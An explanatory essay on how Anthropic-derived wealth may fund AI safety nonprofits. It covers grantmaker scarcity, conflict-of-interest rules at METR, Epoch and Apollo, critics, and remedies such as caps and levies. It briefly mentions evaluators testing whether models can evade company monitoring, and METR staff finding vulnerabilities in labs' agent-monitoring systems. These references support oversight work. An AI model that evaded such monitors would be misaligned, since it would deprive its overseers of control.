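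For AI safety, people who can judge grants may be scarcer than projects. In late 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team had three people investigating grants, and they handled more than $140 million that year. The team had tripled in size, and its grants had risen from $40 million the year before. One of Coefficient's grantmakers said the grants did about as much good per dollar as before, which suggests that good projects had gone unfunded because there were too few people to evaluate them. At the same rate of about $47 million each, the field would need more than 200 such people to give away $10 billion a year. A recent estimate is that between 30 and 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

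New grantmakers might repeat the mistakes of current ones on a larger scale. In *donychristie's shortform*, a forum member argues against quickly spending a $180 billion endowment, because grantmaking is too opaque and depends too much on personal relationships and a few people's fixed views. The member also expects advanced AI soon, and admits that this is a reason to spend quickly.

Others think technology donors exaggerate the shortage. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2026), a technology entrepreneur and the head of a job-training nonprofit argued that existing charities have the talent and ambition to use large sums. They are probably right about some causes. Reich suggested that undecided donors give to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households and can use much more money without inventing anything new. AI safety has no equivalent yet. Buying computing power may come closest,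 but someone still has to choose the experiments.

### What donors and charities were doing in late 2026

Coefficient has chosen to spend faster. Berger said in July that donors with money available should probably do the same, because the most cost-effective funding gaps may close once new donors arrive and charities need to grow before they can use larger gifts. That month Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, explaining that it expected much more funding for such work in future.

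Most of the new donors have not yet shown how quickly they will give. Reich told the Asterisk audience that wealth advisers were encouraging Anthropic's staff to take their tax deductions and leave the money in donor-advised funds for as long as they liked. He urged anyone who used a fund to commit to paying out 10 or 20 percent a year. Berger was less worried because he believed these funds already pay out around 20 percent on average. Reich replied that an average can hide accounts that pay nothing for years, and in a typical year more than a third of accounts make no grants.

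The head of Daffy, which runs such funds for Anthropic's employees, told Pollard that people who work in AI "are giving now", though his company has an interest in attracting them. The US Treasury secretary said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Canelakes reports that the first $500,000 of Anthropic's own gift to San Francisco charities went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two other local groups.

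Two much larger pools of money have no public schedule for spending most of it. Anthropic says its Public Benefit Fund might pay for responses to AI's effects on jobs, but it doesn't say when. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, but that is less than 1 percent of its stake in OpenAI, which *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson 2026) valued at about $130 billion.

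Some charities are preparing for the money without counting on it. GiveDirectly spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. It sends money by mobile phone and sells handsets for about $15 to recipients without one, so it raised investment to build a supply chain for many more phones. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, also expects new support, and its director has met a couple of Anthropic employees. But he told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he sees an important role for midsize donors.

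## Safety organisations funded by people who own AI companies

Some of the nonprofits that Anthropic's employees may soon fund evaluate AI companies, including Anthropic. Suppose a nonprofit whose largest donors are Anthropic employees tests a new Anthropic model and finds that the model can evade the company's monitoring. If the nonprofit publishes the finding, customers may delay their purchases, legislators may step in, and Anthropic's shares may fall. A fall would leave the donors with less to give, because their charitable accounts hold large amounts of Anthropic stock.

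If the accounts hold $200 million and pay out 10 percent a year, and a quarter of that goes to this nonprofit, it gets $5 million a year. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost it $500,000 a year, even if no donor minded the report. If the donors took offence and stopped giving, it would lose the whole $5 million. A single evaluator could therefore lose more by offending its donors than from a fall in the share price. The price matters a great deal to the field as a whole, because a 1 percent fall would take about $2.6 billion off the value of the shares that Anthropic, its founders and its staff have promised for public benefit. That is more than donors are expected to give AI safety nonprofits in 2026.

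### Pressure, self-censorship and selection

A donor could threaten to stop funding a nonprofit evaluator unless it softens its report. Few critics of safety groups allege that donors do this. It would be risky for the donor, because the evaluator could publish the threat.

Organisations can censor themselves even if no donor threatens them. A director who knows which findings would upset donors may delay a report, soften its wording or study something else. Grantmakers can also censor themselves. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that advisers might avoid recommending campaigns to pause AI development to any of their clients, because clients from the AI industry could feel that their money was indirectly supporting the campaigns.

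Donors can shift the balance of opinion in a field without changing anyone's mind, by funding groups that already agree with them. Imagine ten safety groups with ten staff each, five of which want a pause in AI development. If new donors pay for the other five to triple their staff, supporters of a pause fall from half of the field's staff to a quarter. This can happen even if everyone involved is completely honest. Another forum member pointed out that this selection begins with who works at the labs, since people who think it is wrong to build such systems rarely take jobs there, so few of them have shares to donate.

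A rule about gifts can prevent direct pressure from donors, and having a wide range of donors makes self-censorship less tempting. Neither does much to stop donors from choosing organisations that agree with the labs, unless some of the donors disagree with the labs themselves.

### What the organisations accept

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has tightened its rules on donations as lab employees have grown richer. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it was usually stricter in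 practice. METR now refuses all donations made "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small one for Anthropic. Epoch says it asks before each project whether it will keep full editorial control of what it publishes, and that it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Apollo Research also charges AI labs for its tests. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive a fair market price, as they do in older industries.

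| Organisation | Published rule |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money from AI companies and their employees. Accepts free use of their models |
| Epoch AI | Accepts payment from AI companies for projects and names the main ones |
| Apollo Research | Charges companies for evaluations, never according to the result. Refuses other grants or investments from them. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't evaluate it |
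| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses money from frontier AI companies and, at present, from their employees |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published policy on gifts from lab employees in March 2026 |

The entries for Tarbell and the three groups without a policy come from Transformer, which Tarbell publishes.

METR's rule covers the people who work for a lab but not everyone who owns part of one. METR's supporters include Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and individuals from Jane Street. Tallinn and Jane Street have both invested in Anthropic. Those donors could lose money if a METR report hurt Anthropic, although METR has so many other supporters that no single one is likely to have much influence over it.

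Epoch depends much more on one funder, Coefficient Giving, which gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in large gifts whose size Epoch publishes. Its other donors include Tallinn, Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Epoch also keeps part of its funds in AI and chip stocks as a mission hedge, so it has a small financial interest in investors being impressed by the AI progress it measures for the public.

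### Anthropic's rule for its own reviewers

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. The new version recommends that large AI companies pay independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and is married to Anthropic's president, then wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees had friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might become reviewers.

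Whether these two statements conflict depends on what counts as a financial interest. If only owning shares counts, a nonprofit that gets 90 percent of its budget from Anthropic's staff could still qualify. If hoping for donations also counts, the rule would exclude most of the AI safety nonprofits that know how to do the work. The narrower definition is easier to apply, but it allows a reliance on donations that could be far larger than a few shares in a pension fund.

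In September Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of employees, an arrangement he compared to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too many personal ties to the company. METR had disclosed some of those ties itself. Some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts people from the labs. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

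This is a fair objection to relying on donation rules alone. METR can return a donation, but its researchers may still have friends at the lab, and it still needs the lab's permission to see anything that isn't public. Barnes had conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", giving its free access to models as an example.

Anthropic also agreed in September to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture's staff probably have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's do, but Accenture has an incentive to keep Anthropic as a client.

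### Critics who want a harder line

Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient does have ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky used to run it, and Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. But its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, have given up their personal stake in the company, and Moskovitz says every frontier lab should slow down. Coefficient's grantmakers may doubt that protests work, and the refusal alone doesn't show whether that was their reason or whether they disliked the protests' target.

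*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), an essay published by AI Frontiers on the day of Anthropic's listing, makes the charge against the whole movement. Williams thinks effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants humanists to lead instead. The objection to handing the future to AI is separate from the one about money, because a donor with no shares might still welcome a future run by AI, and rules on gifts would not change that.

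Jacobin argues that AI safety grants mostly circulate within a small community and have become "a playground and safety net" for its members. It reports that Coefficient made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks and about $150 million to global health. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health had for many years received much more money than AI. Both can be right, because Robinson was speaking of the whole movement, including GiveWell's many other donors, and Jacobin was counting one funder's grants in one year.

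Those figures don't show that the recipients got the money through friendship, because in a field with few experts, funders and grantees would know each other even if every decision were fair. A better test is whether outsiders fund the same work. METR has support from The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, none of which is part of the effective altruism movement.

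Jacobin also argues that much technical safety research, such as interpretability, makes models more capable. If so, an Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company may be improving its product when she funds such research.

The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. He doubted that companies could resist competitive pressure "unless there's accountability mechanisms for the whole industry". However, he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. That knowledge is the best argument for accepting their donations. Someone who has watched a safety test fail inside a lab can probably spot a useless research proposal faster than a foundation officer can. The argument is weaker when staff fund the people who review their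 employer, because they have a reason to prefer a good result.

### Critics who think the groups are too alarmist

The right makes nearly the opposite complaint. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, reports that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. David Sacks, the White House adviser, calls such groups part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation.

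On social media, Bass (2026) claimed that METR depends on more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, which he says Moskovitz moved to his foundation, Good Ventures. He says the stock pays for warnings about AI, which lead to regulation that protects Anthropic. Moskovitz's spokesman has declined to say which nonprofit holds the stake, and METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete, so some of that money could reach METR through other funds, but Bass hasn't shown that METR relies on it.

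The two camps disagree about the effect of Anthropic's money. Elmore thinks it keeps safety groups from opposing the company, while Sacks and Bass think it makes them more vocal. Donors could produce both effects by choosing to fund people who believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that careful companies should therefore build it under rules those companies can accept. The White House and PauseAI would both dislike a field with these views. Even if the field does hold them, that wouldn't prove that donors were the cause, since many people held this combination of views before Anthropic existed.

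### Evidence of independence

Some people in the AI safety field criticise Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety in September.

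Protesters and former employees show that the community hasn't gone quiet, but they are weak evidence about groups that take the money. The record of donors who own shares is better evidence. Tallinn backed the 2023 call for a pause while he held a stake in Anthropic. Lab employees don't always follow their employer's interests either. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the political donations of OpenAI's staff were closer to Anthropic's position than to that of their own leaders. This is evidence against the idea that owning shares determines how people give, though it is easier to support regulation of your industry than a campaign to stop it.

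METR's work suggests what an evaluator can do without lab money. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Both tests needed the company's permission, so the reports show that a lab will sometimes accept criticism it could have avoided. They can't show how a lab would respond to a finding that threatened a major release.

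What nobody can yet see is the pattern across all grants. Funders publish totals and recipients, but Manifund's survey of them, for example, doesn't sort the recipients by whether they oppose the labs. In March 2026 a forum member offered some predictions that could serve instead. If lab wealth is capturing the field, then within five years:

- money from Anthropic's shares will make up more than 40 percent of funding for AI safety nonprofits;
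- groups that recommend binding limits on the labs will grow more slowly than the rest;
- METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds large funders outside the industry.

The first prediction could easily come true. If other donors keep giving $1.6 billion a year, Anthropic's donors would need to add about $1.1 billion to reach 40 percent. That is 1.5 percent of the $70 billion that employees' pledges and the company's match were worth on November 23. But a large share of the money isn't evidence of capture by itself, so the second prediction matters more. The third looks doubtful so far, because METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But most of Anthropic's shares were still locked up then, so METR hasn't yet had to compete with groups that accept those shares.

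### What happened in medicine

The closest measured parallel is industry funding of drug research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked, and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

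The sponsored studies were at least as rigorous as the others by the usual standards, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias must have come mostly from other choices, perhaps comparing the drug with a weak rival or deciding which results to publish. An AI evaluator could make similar choices in good faith, by testing for dangers that a lab has already dealt with.

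The effect may be smaller in AI safety. A drug company often designs the study itself and owns the data, whereas a donor to a safety group usually gives money for general use and has no role in the research. Some of the gap in medicine may also exist because companies pay for trials of drugs that are likely to work. Finally, a drug company clearly wants its drug to do well, but it is less clear which result an AI company's owner would want, because a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking may both frighten regulators and impress customers.

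Other differences leave more room for a donor's preferences to matter in AI evaluation than in drug research. Drug researchers usually have to register a trial before it starts, and regulators can demand the full data. AI evaluators have no settled standards for what to test or when a result is bad enough to stop a release. Because of these differences, the 34 percent figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for AI, but it is a warning that honest researchers can produce slanted results.

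### Disclosure and blind trusts

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Open Philanthropy required staff who investigated grants to list close relationships and financial interests that might affect their work, and update the list every year. Groups could also publish the share of their income that comes from people with large stakes in AI companies, as one forum member proposed.

Disclosure works only if people learn about the funding in time to act on it. While Epoch was building FrontierMath, the benchmark OpenAI paid for, it told contributors about the funding only if they asked. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* calls this a mistake and promises to tell all contributors in future and to name the funders whenever it releases a benchmark. Even prompt disclosure doesn't make an organisation less dependent on its funders. A reader who learns that Anthropic's staff pay for half of an evaluator's budget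 still can't tell whether the evaluator's latest report is too kind to Anthropic.

In a blind trust, an independent manager controls the assets and doesn't tell the owner what they are. This would do little for an Anthropic employee until the manager had sold her shares and bought something else, because she knows what she put in. The lockup prevents such a sale until 2027. People discussing moves like Carlsmith's have suggested that labs pay their safety staff in cash rather than shares, which would be simpler. This would remove the conflict of interest for future employees, but it would also remove most of the donations.

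### Pooled funds and caps

A pooled fund combines many people's gifts and lets its staff choose the grants. An evaluator supported by the fund doesn't know whose money it has received, and an angry donor can't easily withdraw it. But pooling makes selection worse if a few grantmakers with similar views run the funds. Coefficient has called for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", and Transformer points out that this will fail if Anthropic's employees leave their decisions to Coefficient.

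An organisation can cap the share of its budget that comes from any one donor, but this isn't enough when many donors' wealth depends on the same company. If ten Anthropic employees each supply 5 percent of a budget, they supply half of it together, and a fall in Anthropic's value would make them all poorer at once. METR's old rule avoided this by capping the combined share from lab employees.

A strict cap can also leave a lot of money unused. If the cap is *c* and other donors give *D*, the most that a group can accept from lab employees is *D* × *c* / (1 − *c*). For a field that receives $1.6 billion a year from everyone else:

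| Cap on lab employees' share of funding | Most they could give each year |
|---|---|
| 50% | $1.6 billion |
| 33% | $0.8 billion |
| 20% | $0.4 billion |
| 10% | $0.2 billion |

If Anthropic's employees gave away a tenth of their pledged and matched shares each year and half of that went to AI safety, they would offer $3.5 billion a year. Even if safety organisations capped such funding at 50 percent, they would have to turn most of it away.

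Not every safety organisation needs the same funding rule, though. Other researchers can repeat a technical experiment whoever paid for it, but an evaluator's readers have to trust its judgement of confidential evidence. Lab employees could pay for the experiments, and Coefficient could move the money this saves to evaluators and to groups that oppose the labs. METR's $71 million suggests that a well-known evaluator can afford to refuse lab money, even though it has to compete with the labs' salaries to hire researchers. A small protest group would find refusing harder, and the plan helps it only if Coefficient, or someone else without AI shares, wants to fund it.

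### Public money

Governments own few AI shares and could pay for evaluations without donors' money. METR already lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But governments can also put pressure on the researchers they fund. A White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and an administration with that view is unlikely to pay generously for reports on AI risk or to let researchers write them without interference.

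A compulsory levy on AI companies could also fund evaluators. Amodei himself draws a comparison with bank supervision, and the regulator of America's national banks pays its staff largely from fees that the banks can't refuse to pay. Nor can a bank replace an examiner it dislikes.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that from January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill and argues that credible audits require deep access to information that companies keep private. The law only partly secures auditors' independence, because the developer still hires the auditor, who will want the contract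 again the following year.
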